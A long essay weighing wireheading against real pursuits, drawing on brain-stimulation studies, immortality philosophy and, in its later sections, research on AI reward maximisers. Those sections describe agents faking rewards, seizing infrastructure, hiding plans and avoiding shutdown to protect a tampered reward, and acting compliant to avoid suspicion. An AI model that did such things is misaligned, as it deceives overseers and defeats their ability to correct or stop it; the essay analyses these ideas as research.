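The marsh calculation gave the mother 10 units of pleasure a year from the droud and 4 from her work, assuming that neither would wear out. That is a big assumption over fifty years and a much bigger one over five thousand. Owen Jennison died within weeks, so Niven never had to decide whether the current would still have pleased him at ninety. A long life favors work if the droud's pleasure fades while real work stays interesting, but it favors the droud if people eventually tire of everything except the current.

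### What rats and patients did

Olds and Milner tested their rats in a box with a large lever on two consecutive days, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Pressing the lever delivered current to the brain in some periods and did nothing in others, so they could tell whether the rats were working for the current or just pressing. Olds later reported on electrodes at 76 points in rats' brains. The rats sought the current at 36 points, avoided it at 11, and didn't seem motivated either way at the other 29.

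Rats press a lever several thousand times an hour when it stimulates the most effective sites in the brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review about treating depression, describes rats that run uphill and leap over hurdles to reach the lever, endure shocks to their feet, or press for 24 hours or more until they collapse. It also includes an unpublished story about a macaque that wouldn't let go of the switch. At first the experimenter had to wait for the animal to give up, but then a mechanic at the air-force base used a motor from an aeroplane's landing gear to pull the switch away.

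Some rats have starved when experimenters offered them food and brain stimulation together for a limited time each day, because they spent that time on the stimulation. A rat with both levers available all day could press for hours and still fit in a meal. The experiment therefore shows a very strong preference, but it doesn't show that every rat with an electrode will starve.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleagues at Tulane University tried similar experiments on people. In one from 1963, which *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes, a 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight brain structures and could work a lever and a button. The researchers labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive", and kept changing which ones he controlled and how strong the current was. In 1972 Heath reported on a man he called B-19, who described feelings of pleasure,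 alertness and warmth. He protested whenever anyone took the device away and begged to use it a few more times. (Heath was trying to make the man, who was gay, heterosexual. No ethics committee would allow that today.)

Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported the closest thing to a real droud in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's brain to treat chronic pain, and she could adjust the current at home. She began spending whole days stimulating herself, neglected her family and stopped washing. By the time her family intervened, she had an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She had sometimes asked them to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

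Each of these human reports describes a single patient, so we can't use them to estimate how common such reactions would be. But they show that a person can neglect nearly everything else for electrical stimulation.

### Wanting without liking

Researchers after Olds argued that when an animal presses a lever thousands of times an hour for an electric current, the pressing may show only how much it wants the current, not whether it enjoys it. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* reports that Olds first took the pressing as a sign of enjoyment.

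In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that makes an animal go after it. They usually occur together but depend on different brain circuits. Wanting relies on a large, robust system that uses dopamine, while liking depends on a few small "hedonic hotspots" that are easily disrupted. Berridge suggests that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

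Researchers measure liking in a rat by dripping sugar solution into its mouth, so that it doesn't have to fetch anything, and watching its face. A rat that likes the taste sticks out its tongue rhythmically. Destroying dopamine cells doesn't reduce this reaction. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein instead stimulated rats' brains at sites where the current made them eat greedily. The rats seemed to like the taste no better than before, and perhaps less.

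One of Heath's patients described a similar experience. Of the buttons he could choose from, he most often pressed one that made him feel he was about to remember something, even though it wasn't the most pleasant. He kept pressing it because he could never quite grasp the memory, and this frustrated him.

Studies of rats given sugar provide good evidence that wanting and liking can separate, but the evidence from people with brain electrodes is weaker. One such patient, B-19, said that he felt pleasure, and it would be rash to dismiss his report. Some electrodes probably produce both pleasure and craving, while others produce mostly craving.

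Someone buying a droud couldn't stipulate, as a philosopher can, that it gives pleasure. If it produced only craving, a hedonist should think it worthless, but its owner might still fight anyone who tried to take it away. So a wirehead's refusal to unplug is poor evidence that he feels pleasure. Similarly, we can learn what drives a reward maximiser from its behaviour, but not whether it feels anything.

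### Whether the current wears out

The common claim that brain stimulation, unlike food or drugs, produces no tolerance conflates tolerance with satiety. Satiety means having had enough for now, as after a large dinner, while tolerance means needing more to get the same effect, as a regular drinker does.

The main evidence is about satiety, which depends on the part of the brain being stimulated. Olds gave rats 48 hours with a lever that stimulated their brains through electrodes. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed it until they were exhausted and showed no sign of satiety. Those with electrodes in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, slowed down sharply after four to eight hours.

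Even at the best sites, steady pressing shows only that the current still motivates. A smoker can smoke as much as ever while enjoying it less. Portenoy's patient kept adjusting the dial and tampered with the device to get a stronger current, which is at least consistent with tolerance. Forty-eight hours is also a short trial for a device meant for lifelong use, since fifty years is about 9,000 times as long.

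The marsh calculation would change a lot if pleasure faded. Suppose the droud gives the mother 10 units of pleasure in the first year and 3% less in each year after that. Over 50 years she gets about 261 units instead of 500. The farm would then be the better choice if her family lasted beyond year 50, instead of year 170. If her pleasure in her work faded at the same rate, that threshold would be about year 98.

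Engineers might one day build a droud, or wireheading device, whose pleasure never fades. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, and the philosophical question assumes that the device works. But a fair comparison would then have to let the same engineers help with real pursuits too.

### The woman who had tried everything

The best-known argument that real pursuits wear out comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who published it in 1973. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos's father, a court physician, gave her an elixir, and she has stayed the same age for 300 years. As Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, recount, she has become cold and indifferent, and finds that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose and dies. (Williams gave her biological age as 42, which was his own age when he delivered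 the lecture. In the play she seems to be 37.)

Williams thought that Elina Makropulos had run out of categorical desires, the desires that give someone a reason to go on living. A mother's wish to see her daughter grow up is one. Her wish for a filling is only conditional, because she wants it if she is going to live, but it doesn't give her a reason to live.

Pereira and Timmerman (2020) reconstruct the argument as a dilemma in *The (un)desirability of immortality*. Given enough time, the mother will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she has now. If her character stays the same, only so many kinds of experience can make sense to her, and once she has had them all she will be intolerably bored. If her character changes, she can acquire new desires, but they will be for things that mean nothing to her today, so she has no reason now to want that future.

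Pereira and Timmerman describe a case by Jeff McMahan that supports the second half of the dilemma, which can seem too strict. In it, you are twenty and will die within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more happy years, but you would lose your present friends, hate the sports you enjoy, and spend your time on projects that now seem bizarre. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

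Part of the horror may come from the suddenness. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a life to a rope of overlapping threads, in which no single project has to last the whole length. Marya Schechtman replies that people can also lose their identity slowly, and Pereira and Timmerman add the example of gradually becoming obsessed with golf. David Benatar has a better reply to Williams. Small children have none of the projects they will have at forty, and many would be dismayed to hear about them, but they plainly have a reason to want to grow up. If so, a change of desires doesn't remove every reason to live on, though it may weaken some, as it did for the nobleman who feared his middle age.

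This half of the dilemma doesn't support wireheading. A droud that left the mother wanting only the current would change her more than three centuries of ordinary life would. If changing that much gives her no reason to want a future, she has no reason to want the wireheaded one either.

### Pleasures and projects that come round again

The other half of the dilemma is that an unchanging person must get bored. Three hundred years seems early for that, and Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt that everyone would eventually get bored. Some people find almost everything interesting, and others are happy with very little. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, imagines a person who walks at dawn, gardens for a couple of hours, and drinks a glass of wine at sunset. It isn't clear that such a person must ever tire of this life.

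John Martin Fischer had earlier distinguished "self-exhausting" pleasures, which people want only once or a few times, from "repeatable" ones. Climbing Everest may be self-exhausting. Good meals, music and sex are repeatable if you leave enough time between them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

Lamont's example works partly because thirst comes back. A glass of water is delicious to someone who is thirsty, but people who have just drunk three don't want a fourth. Electrical stimulation of some brain sites seems to work without a returning appetite, which makes it seem so well suited to eternity. But ordinary pleasures can renew themselves without an electrode, because the thirst that we satisfy with one glass returns and makes the next one good.

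Fischer admits that a life of repeatable pleasures would leave out much of what people value, including love, achievement and helping others. He claims only that such pleasures would give someone a reason not to die, and a wireheaded person could say the same about their own pleasure.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's other reply does not support wireheading. Many desires are about something besides the person who has them, and there is no reason to expect these to run out. New diseases appear while researchers cure old ones, and by the time a reader finishes every interesting novel, people will have written more. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams's supporters picture our projects as a large library with a fixed stock of books, when in fact people keep adding more.

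Shelly Kagan, whom Pereira and Timmerman quote, thinks that new items aren't enough. After seeing billions of pictures, you might find one you hadn't seen and still get nothing new from it. Pereira and Timmerman turn this into the principle that after you have satisfied a desire some number of times, satisfying it again has no value. They object that we have no basis for saying how fast the value should fall, and that the principle seems wrong for friendship, since it would be strange to refuse a friend because you had already had enough of them.

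Even if Kagan is right about pictures, his point is about what a person gets out of looking at them. Cooking the thousandth dinner for her children may bore the mother, but it feeds them as well as the first did. Thaddeus Metz similarly argues that Mother Teresa's life would have been meaningful because of the people she helped, even if every minute of her work with the poor had bored her. Boredom is therefore bad for someone who works for others, but the work can still be worth doing. Boredom threatens the value of the work mainly when she does it for her own interest or enjoyment.

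Nobody has lived long enough to test whether pleasure or real pursuits hold up over a very long life. Gorman accepts that some people might enjoy an immortal life but argues that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Pereira and Timmerman reply that turning immortality down is also a gamble, because you might miss an unlimited amount of good. Choosing the wire is no safer than choosing real pursuits, and the mother at least knows how she feels about her work after twenty years of it.

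### Values without a deadline

Samuel Scheffler had a different worry. He thought that a life without death would lose its values even if it never became boring. John Danaher, writing for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds three reasons in Scheffler's lecture:

- We measure success by stages of life, so learning to read is an achievement at six but not at forty.
- Ideas such as loss, danger, health and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die.
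- Choices matter because time is short, and somebody who chooses one thing gives up another.

Danaher points out that the argument is about people who cannot die. Most supporters of life extension instead want a life without ageing, in which they could still die by accident or by choice. Their time would be plentiful but not unlimited. Scheffler argues in *Fear, Death, and Confidence* that it is reasonable to fear death, so he was not recommending early death.

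If Scheffler were right that projects would lose their value without a deadline, true immortals might have a reason to choose wireheading. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, observes that a pain can hurt at a particular moment whatever happens at other times. Pleasure presumably works the same way. If it kept its value when projects did not, it would be all an immortal had left. Scheffler might not accept this, because he doubted that we can simply assume immortals would feel pleasure and pain.

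But a project can have a deadline even if its owner never dies. Ferrero argues that what matters is the scarcity of opportunities. Each choice makes some options available and rules out others, some of them permanently, even for someone who lives forever. An immortal mother who spends her daughter's childhood draining a marsh can drain another marsh later, but her daughter won't be five again. Greene adds that immortals could devote themselves to mortals, whose time is short.

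Niko Kolodny, whom Greene quotes, observes that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning to do things, although they hardly understand that they will die. So caring about something can't require much thought about one's own death.

### Fun theory and the table legs

Williams and Scheffler asked whether a very long life could be good at all. In a series of essays in 2008 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what such a life would have to contain to be good, and called the subject fun theory. He thought a good future should give people better challenges instead of removing them all, and should keep offering things that are new in a deep sense. For example, noughts and crosses stops being fun once you understand it, and changing the colour of the board doesn't help. He also suggested that people should gradually become more intelligent. They would get bored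 sooner, but could take on problems they couldn't understand before.

Capability can't keep growing at a steady percentage rate forever. Someone who had to become 1% more capable each year to stay interested would need to be about 10^43 times as capable after 10,000 years. To stay interested over a very long life, a person would need slower growth, or pleasures that didn't depend on growth.

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that we should want to keep boredom. An agent without it might try a few options, find the best, and repeat it until the end of time. The standard mathematical example is a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. If the machines never change, the number of plays worth making on the worse ones grows only with the logarithm of the total number of plays. A gambler who needs 100 such plays out of 1,000 needs only about 200 out of a million,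 so the share falls from 10% to 0.02%. A simple reward maximiser would therefore spend a larger share of a longer life repeating its best option.

That doesn't show the gambler is making a mistake. An agent that doesn't value variety loses nothing by its own standards when it repeats an experience, and Greene's gardener may lose very little. Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for people who already want more from life than the same best moment repeated.

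He illustrated the problem with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer is a simulated mind with unlimited time, and a program periodically gives him a new passion. At one point the passion is carpentry, and he has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

### Whether boredom favours the wire

Someone expecting a very long life could argue for a droud on the grounds that every real project eventually ends or becomes dull. A droud's current acts directly on the brain, so an engineer can keep it as enjoyable as it was on the first day. On this argument, the longer the life, the larger the part of it in which the droud is the only thing left to enjoy.

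This argument overlooks that an engineer who could keep the droud delightful for 5,000 years could presumably keep the violin interesting for as long. Greene points out that doctors already treat anxiety and depression by changing the brain, and nobody thinks the patient has become someone else. If mental states depend on physical ones, future doctors should be able to treat boredom too. To show that boredom is inevitable, someone would have to prove that nobody could remain the same person without it, and Greene finds no good argument for that.

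Peer's table legs suggest an objection. If somebody edits the mother to find anything fascinating, her fascination may be as fake as the pleasure of wireheading. That depends on why she is bored. If she is bored with cooking for her children, her boredom has no bearing on whether they are hungry, and removing it helps her do what she values. If she is a mathematician who is bored because she has understood a subject completely, her boredom is accurate, and removing it would give her the feeling of discovery when there is nothing left to discover.

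A gentler way to stay interested is to forget past experiences. Christopher Belshaw remarks that his boredom at seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time depends on remembering the other nineteen. Greene thinks that in the best very long life, a person would have a memory like ours, fairly accurate about recent years and gradually weaker about earlier ones. He advises keeping very similar experiences at least a few hundred years apart. Roy Perrett finds such a life "nauseating", because the person keeps losing their progress.

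Perrett is right about the mathematician, who would be proving old theorems while believing they were new. He is less convincing about *Hamlet*, because someone who goes to the theatre to enjoy the play still succeeds if they also enjoyed it four centuries earlier. Similarly, a mother who fed a village for a thousand years would still have fed it even if she forgot the first nine hundred.

So boredom gives the long-lived mother a reason to choose the wire only if she can have the droud repaired but can't have her boredom treated. That could happen, because the droud is one machine with one effect, while there may be many kinds of boredom. The electrode might arrive centuries before a treatment for boredom does. In the meantime, she could use a droud to make dull but useful work bearable.

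### Leaving the wire until last

A long life also gives a person time for both real pursuits and pleasure. Greene imagines someone who lives an ordinary life and then, instead of dying, retires to a machine that keeps them in permanent euphoria. He argues that the euphoria can't make the earlier years worthless, since death doesn't make them worthless either. Even Nozick, who thought life outside his experience machine was better, didn't claim that life inside it was worse than death.

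The marsh calculation changes if the mother can retire. In the earlier version, once she chose the marsh, she got 4 units of pleasure a year for the rest of her life. Suppose instead that she drains it for 20 years and then uses the droud while the farm runs without her. She gives up 6 units of pleasure a year while draining, or 120 units in total. The farm does 2 units of good a year from year 20, so it makes up for this loss by year 80. Her lifespan no longer matters, provided that she lives to finish the marsh.

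The order matters because the current may change what she wants. She can drain the marsh first and still have the droud afterwards, but if she starts with the droud, she may never drain the marsh. Portenoy's patient couldn't keep away from her device even after asking her family to take it.

A true immortal might have the opposite difficulty and keep putting off the bliss, because there would always be another marsh and an eternity of bliss would lose nothing by starting twenty years later. Greene mentions a similar puzzle that the economist Tjalling Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". If waiting always allows a bigger treat later, someone who values all times equally will never have it. Greene thinks immortals might solve this by slightly preferring pleasures that come sooner. Never reaching the droud would do no harm if the mother cared more about the marshes,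 but if she cared more about pleasure, she would need to set a date to start using it.

### Bliss that still responds to events

David Pearce, a British philosopher and the author of *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), hopes that people won't have to choose between wireheading and their children. He wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering without giving everyone the same constant bliss. Under his proposed "gradients of bliss", people would always feel wonderful, but somewhat less so when things go badly.

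Suppose we measure the mother's mood on a scale where zero is neutral. The figures are invented.

| | Daughter recovers | Ordinary day | Daughter has a fever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mood now | 5 | 0 | −8 |
| On a constant wire | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| With gradients of bliss | 60 | 55 | 47 |

On the wire, a mother's mood doesn't depend on how her daughter is doing. With gradients, her daughter's fever still lowers her mood by 8 units, as it does now, so she has the same signal to call a doctor. On average, she is about as happy as a wirehead. Some people already seem to live a little like this. They are cheerful by temperament but still interested in other people.

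Raising mood by the same amount every day preserves the differences between days, but it may still change some behaviour. If the mother cared only about her own mood, adding 55 units to every day wouldn't change her choices as long as none of them affected how long she lived. But it would make each extra day of life much more valuable to her, so she would be less willing to risk catching a dangerous fever by nursing her daughter. A mother who acts for her daughter's sake wouldn't reason this way, because she isn't adding up her own moods.

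A small drop in bliss might not do everything that pain does. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation, feels hardly any pain or anxiety. She has sometimes noticed that she was burning herself only when she smelled the burning. Pearce's proposal would need some other warning that people couldn't ignore.

The harder objection is that love requires real sorrow when a loved one suffers. On these figures, the mother would feel far better on the day her daughter fell ill than she feels now on the best day of her life, and some people would call that contentment another counterfeit. But the daughter needs a doctor more than she needs her mother to be sad. If the mother sees clearly that her daughter is ill, wants her to recover and does what she can, she still has most of what the droud put at risk.

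### When nothing needs doing

Pearce's mother still has a daughter to nurse, but Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what people would live for if nobody needed them. He supposes that humanity develops superintelligent machines safely and shares the benefits well. Our efforts would then serve no practical purpose, and we could change human nature however we liked. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with older, "shallow" utopias, which still had problems but handled them better.

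In his review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that losing paid work is the easier problem. Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could teach people to live well without jobs. The deeper problem is that leisure might lose its point too. Tiny robots could keep us fit while we slept, and a machine could edit a language into our brains, so we would have no practical reason to go running or study languages.

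Bostrom is fairly optimistic, according to Hammerton. People could have immense pleasure and experiences of great beauty, with enhanced minds to appreciate them. Machines could also design challenges for them, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". Metz's theory of meaning requires more, namely that people produce something good in the world. Bostrom replies that someone who loves and appreciates what is good may already have a meaningful life, and he offers his own theory that allows this.

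Hammerton finds this plausible but unfinished. Bostrom suggests that rich experiences could make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't say how much of one is worth how much of the other. He also doesn't defend his theory of meaning systematically against its rivals. Someone deciding whether to use a droud in such a world would need the exchange rate between experience and meaning. A person who gives meaning little weight might choose the wire over the beautiful landscapes if its pleasure were stronger.

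Appreciation separates Bostrom's utopians from wireheads because it requires attention to something. A person who loves a piece of music has to listen to it, and a person who admires her daughter has to notice what her daughter is like. Electrical stimulation of the brain gives pleasure without any such attention. Artificial purpose is closer to a game, in which players know they could have chosen another goal. That will be enough for some people, but others want to be needed, and a machine that invented a need for them would be deceiving them.

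Even in a solved world, machines could replace the mother only where it didn't matter who did the work. They could drain the marsh, cook better dinners and cure every fever. But if her daughter wanted her mother at the wedding, a perfect copy wouldn't do, and the mother would have to leave the armchair to go.

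## What a lasting counterfeit needs in order to survive

Owen Jennison starved because he never left his armchair. Anyone who wants more than a few weeks of bliss needs food, working equipment and protection from people who might switch off the current, and a droud supplies none of these. A long life on the wire may therefore require a lot of attention to the real world.

Ring and Orseau first gave a delusion box to agents that nothing could destroy, so those agents had nothing to lose by faking what they saw. In the second half of their paper, the agents are mortal. Each agent's program sits inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it, and the agent "dies" when it loses the program that pursued its aims.

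### An agent that only has to survive

For comparison, Ring and Orseau defined a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step when its program is intact and 0 otherwise. They then asked whether a mortal reward maximiser with a delusion box would behave any differently. Their answer assumes some special conditions:

- The environment can replace the agent's program with only one other, a "simpleton" that takes the same action for ever and sets the box to show a reward of 0.
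- The agent can fake its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else.
- The agent already knows how its environment works, and it looks as far ahead as the survival agent does.

While its program is intact, the reward maximiser does best by making the box show a reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton takes over, the reward drops to 0. The survival agent also gets 1 while its program is intact and 0 otherwise, so if the two agents have the same horizon, they will choose the same actions, and the reward maximiser, once it has the box, will act only to keep its program intact.

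Ring and Orseau expected real agents that learn from reward to behave in much the same way under reasonable circumstances, but they argued this only for the special case. The result depends heavily on the simpleton's reward of 0, because the agent would have no reason to protect its program if the box kept showing 1 after the takeover.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a certain idealised agent treats death, defined as the point after which it observes nothing more, as a reward of 0 forever. The agent avoids any action it knows to be fatal if ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but takes a fatal action whenever it can if every reward is negative. A wirehead whose rewards ran from −1 to 0 could fake a 0 at every step, but it would value that no more than death. So a wirehead has a reason to make its bliss last only if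 it counts each further moment as a gain.

### What it costs to keep the bliss going

A wirehead that counts further moments as a gain needs to know about power cuts, floods and engineers who might tamper with it. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for a goal-seeking agent to reach a safe state before it starts using the delusion box.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) imagine a machine whose reward is a number that somebody types at a keyboard in Oxford. The machine might seize the keyboard, but they suggest it could need control over all existing infrastructure to be sure of keeping it. Their argument is informal. A machine that cared only about the next hour would need much less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related argument that a machine has a reason to avoid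 shutdown and hide its plans even before it tampers with its reward, if it expects to control that reward later. Until then, it might do its job only to avoid suspicion.

The longer a wirehead wants its bliss to last, the more it has to know and do. That still isn't pursuing real values, because the wirehead may understand the power station that supplies it perfectly and not care about anyone else who depends on it.

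Its curiosity may also be narrow. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns deletion a high enough probability, it never tries the action again, even if the danger has gone. Similarly, a wirehead whose current once failed when she opened a window might keep the window shut for a thousand years. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to stay intact, but it does so to keep learning, and it would place no value on a safe life in which it learned nothing.

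The reward maximiser in the special case has a great advantage over a person because it can guard its power supply while the box shows a reward of 1, so it loses no reward by doing so. A human wirehead may be too absorbed to notice a fire in her kitchen, and if she has to unplug to look after herself, she gives up pleasure while she is unplugged.

Suppose the mother gets 10 units of pleasure a year while plugged into the droud and none while unplugged. If she never unplugs, she faces a constant risk of death and lives five more years on average. If she spends a quarter of her time cooking, seeing doctors and checking the wiring, she gets 7.5 units a year and lives 50 more years on average. The table shows how much total pleasure she can expect if something else is certain to kill her after a given time.

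| Certain death after | Never unplugs | Unplugs for a quarter of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 9 | 7 |
| 10 years | 43 | 68 |
| 50 years | 50 | 237 |

The two plans are equal at about 3.4 years. A mother with less time than that does better to neglect herself, but one with more should spend part of her life off the wire, even if she cares only about pleasure.

Long survival could also make a wirehead careless. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which keeps surviving real risks becomes more and more confident that its environment is safe, because only its own death would prove it wrong. Suppose she at first thinks her shelter is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 1% risk of death each year. After 100 years she will be 73% sure that it is safe, and after 500 years more than 99% sure. Her reasoning is sound, but anyone who happened to survive 500 years in the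 dangerous shelter would reach the same conclusion.

### Forging the clock

In an online discussion of machines that learn from reward, one commenter imagined a machine that tapes down its own reward button and then fights anyone who tries to remove the tape. Another thought a really clever machine would solder the wires together instead, then tamper with the part of itself that adds up reward over time. If it can forge its reward, it can also forge its measure of how long the reward has lasted, and set its memory to the state it would have reached after an eternity of bliss. It would then gain nothing from a long future and have no reason to protect itself.

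The second commenter suggested calling this "wire-clocking". They already thought guarding the button was an imperfect solution, because an asteroid might hit the machine before it finished its defences.

The objection is right about some agents. Suppose an agent's utility is a total stored in its memory, like the chess robot's count of wins, and it cares only about the highest total it ever records. It can write the largest possible number immediately, and nothing later can improve on that. But if it wants the number to stay there, it has to stop people from resetting it. If the total has no upper limit, the agent may also want ever more memory to store longer numbers, as a commenter in another discussion pointed out.

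The reward maximiser with the delusion box predicts its reward at each of a fixed number of future steps and adds up the predictions. If somebody is going to dismantle it tomorrow, it predicts only one more day of reward, even if it sets its clock forward a million years. It also has reason to keep its defences even if an asteroid might get through them, because an imperfect defence adds more expected reward than none.

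Orseau and Ring's later paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, considers environments that can rewrite an agent's memory. One such environment might let the record grow by ten steps, cut off the last five, change the final observation that remains, and repeat. After 1,000 steps, the record would show only about 500. An agent can sometimes detect a forgery by finding a recorded action it would never have taken, but here it would have chosen every recorded action. An agent that knows about such tampering can't be sure what time it is. Even so, Orseau and Ring define the value of its behaviour as a sum over the steps that really happen, whatever the record shows.

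An agent that rewrites its own goals could end up protecting the result or being indifferent to its own shutdown. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to install a new utility function that returns 1 for everything. In the worst case, the program then aims only to survive so that its false success continues. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being shut down. The paper leaves the exact conditions open, but the obvious candidate is how the new function scores a shutdown. If that also counts as 1 for ever, the program has no reason to avoid it.

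One online commenter added that an agent which gives every outcome the same score can no longer plan, since no action looks better than any other. That would make it easy to switch off. But an agent that counts real future rewards could foresee this, and would prefer a way of faking them that let it keep planning.

People could fake duration too. If the mother spends one evening on a droud and comes away with a false memory of 300 blissful years, a hedonist should count the evening's pleasure and any pleasure the memory later gives her, but not the 300 years.

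It would be different if the device sped up her mind, so that she really had 300 years of experience in an evening. *The subject in subjective time* argues that welfare depends on how much time a person experiences, and suggests measuring this by how fast the mind works relative to events outside it. On that view, she would have lived those 300 years. She would also have more reason to protect the droud, because each further evening would give her another 300 years.

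### Who outlasts whom

A wirehead that stops looking after itself will probably not last long, whatever it believes about the time. Tomasik (2014) observes that an animal that never got bored might exploit a single source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst. If a drug is common where a species lives, evolution will eventually favour animals that don't find it very rewarding. He asked the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber whether artificial minds were likely to wirehead, and Schmidhuber replied that the survivors would be the ones that didn't.

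Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 minds accept a wire and the other 100 refuse. Each year, a wirehead has a 20% chance of being destroyed and a refuser has a 1% chance. After 20 years, about 10 wireheads and 82 refusers remain, so the refusers' share has grown from 10% to nearly 90%.

We can't conclude from this that the survivors chose better. On these figures, a wirehead lasts for about 5 years on average and a refuser for about 100. Suppose an ordinary life contains 4 units of pleasure a year, or 400 in all. If the wire gives 10 units a year, the average wirehead gets only 50, and a hedonist should say that the refusers chose better. If the wire gives 100 units a year, the average wirehead gets 500, and the hedonist should say that the wireheads chose better, even though the refusers still outlive them.

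People who want something besides pleasure have no more reason than people who want only pleasure to judge a choice by whether it helps them survive. A mother who dies rescuing her children from a fire hasn't made a mistake just because a more cautious neighbour outlives her. Tomasik says he doesn't value spreading his genes for its own sake, although evolution shaped him to do things that spread them. He also notes that much of what people enjoy, including films and video games, could put them at a disadvantage against a species without such tastes. If being outlasted showed that someone had chosen badly, it would count against these pleasures as well as wireheading.

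Selection may not favour minds that refuse to wirehead. It removes those that neglect themselves, but the reward maximiser with the delusion box does nothing except protect itself. A well-guarded wirehead could outlast somebody who takes risks for other people. Tomasik suggests that many animals don't fake their rewards simply because they don't know how, so their survival is little evidence of what they would do if they could.

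### A wire with reliable caretakers

Now suppose someone offers the mother a droud and caretakers who will feed her, wash her and repair the equipment. She no longer has to unplug for a quarter of her time, and she needn't end up like Jennison.

Pearce, in the 2026 edition of *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, quotes the Dalai Lama as saying in 2005 that he would be "the first patient" for a riskless electrode that removed negative emotions without impairing intelligence and the critical mind. Caretakers can reduce the risk of a droud, but they can't stop it from impairing its user's judgement.

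The mother has to decide beforehand how far to trust the caretakers, because once she is on the wire she may be unable to notice that they have become careless, or to do anything about it. If the arrangement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. For a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, the yearly risk must be about 0.2%, and for the same chance of lasting 5,000 years, about 0.002%.

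If she wanted only to feel that she was safe forever, the droud might give her that feeling on the first evening, and she would no longer need the caretakers. But if she wants 50 more years of pleasure, she still needs them to come every morning, however safe she feels.

Those people must also stay off the wire, at least while they are working. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) warn in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* that people who wirehead may stop taking part in outside activities. If everybody in the village accepts the same offer, nobody will be left to change the sheets. Machines could do it, but then somebody has to keep them reliable. The commenter who worried about ever-growing memories saw a similar difficulty with artificial wireheads. A short planning horizon and a ceiling on reward might make an artificial wirehead safe, but it could still build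 helpers without either limit.

A short stay needs far less protection, and for a weekend on the droud, a neighbour with a spare key would do. This makes wireheading easier to arrange for a short time, although the mother still has to ask what else she could do with the weekend. If the caretakers were perfectly reliable, the need for protection would give her no reason to refuse a long stay either, and she could even outlive the people who refused.

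She would still have to consider how the arrangement would affect the caretakers. The people she could trust longest might be her own children, who would have to give up part of their lives to keep her in the armchair.
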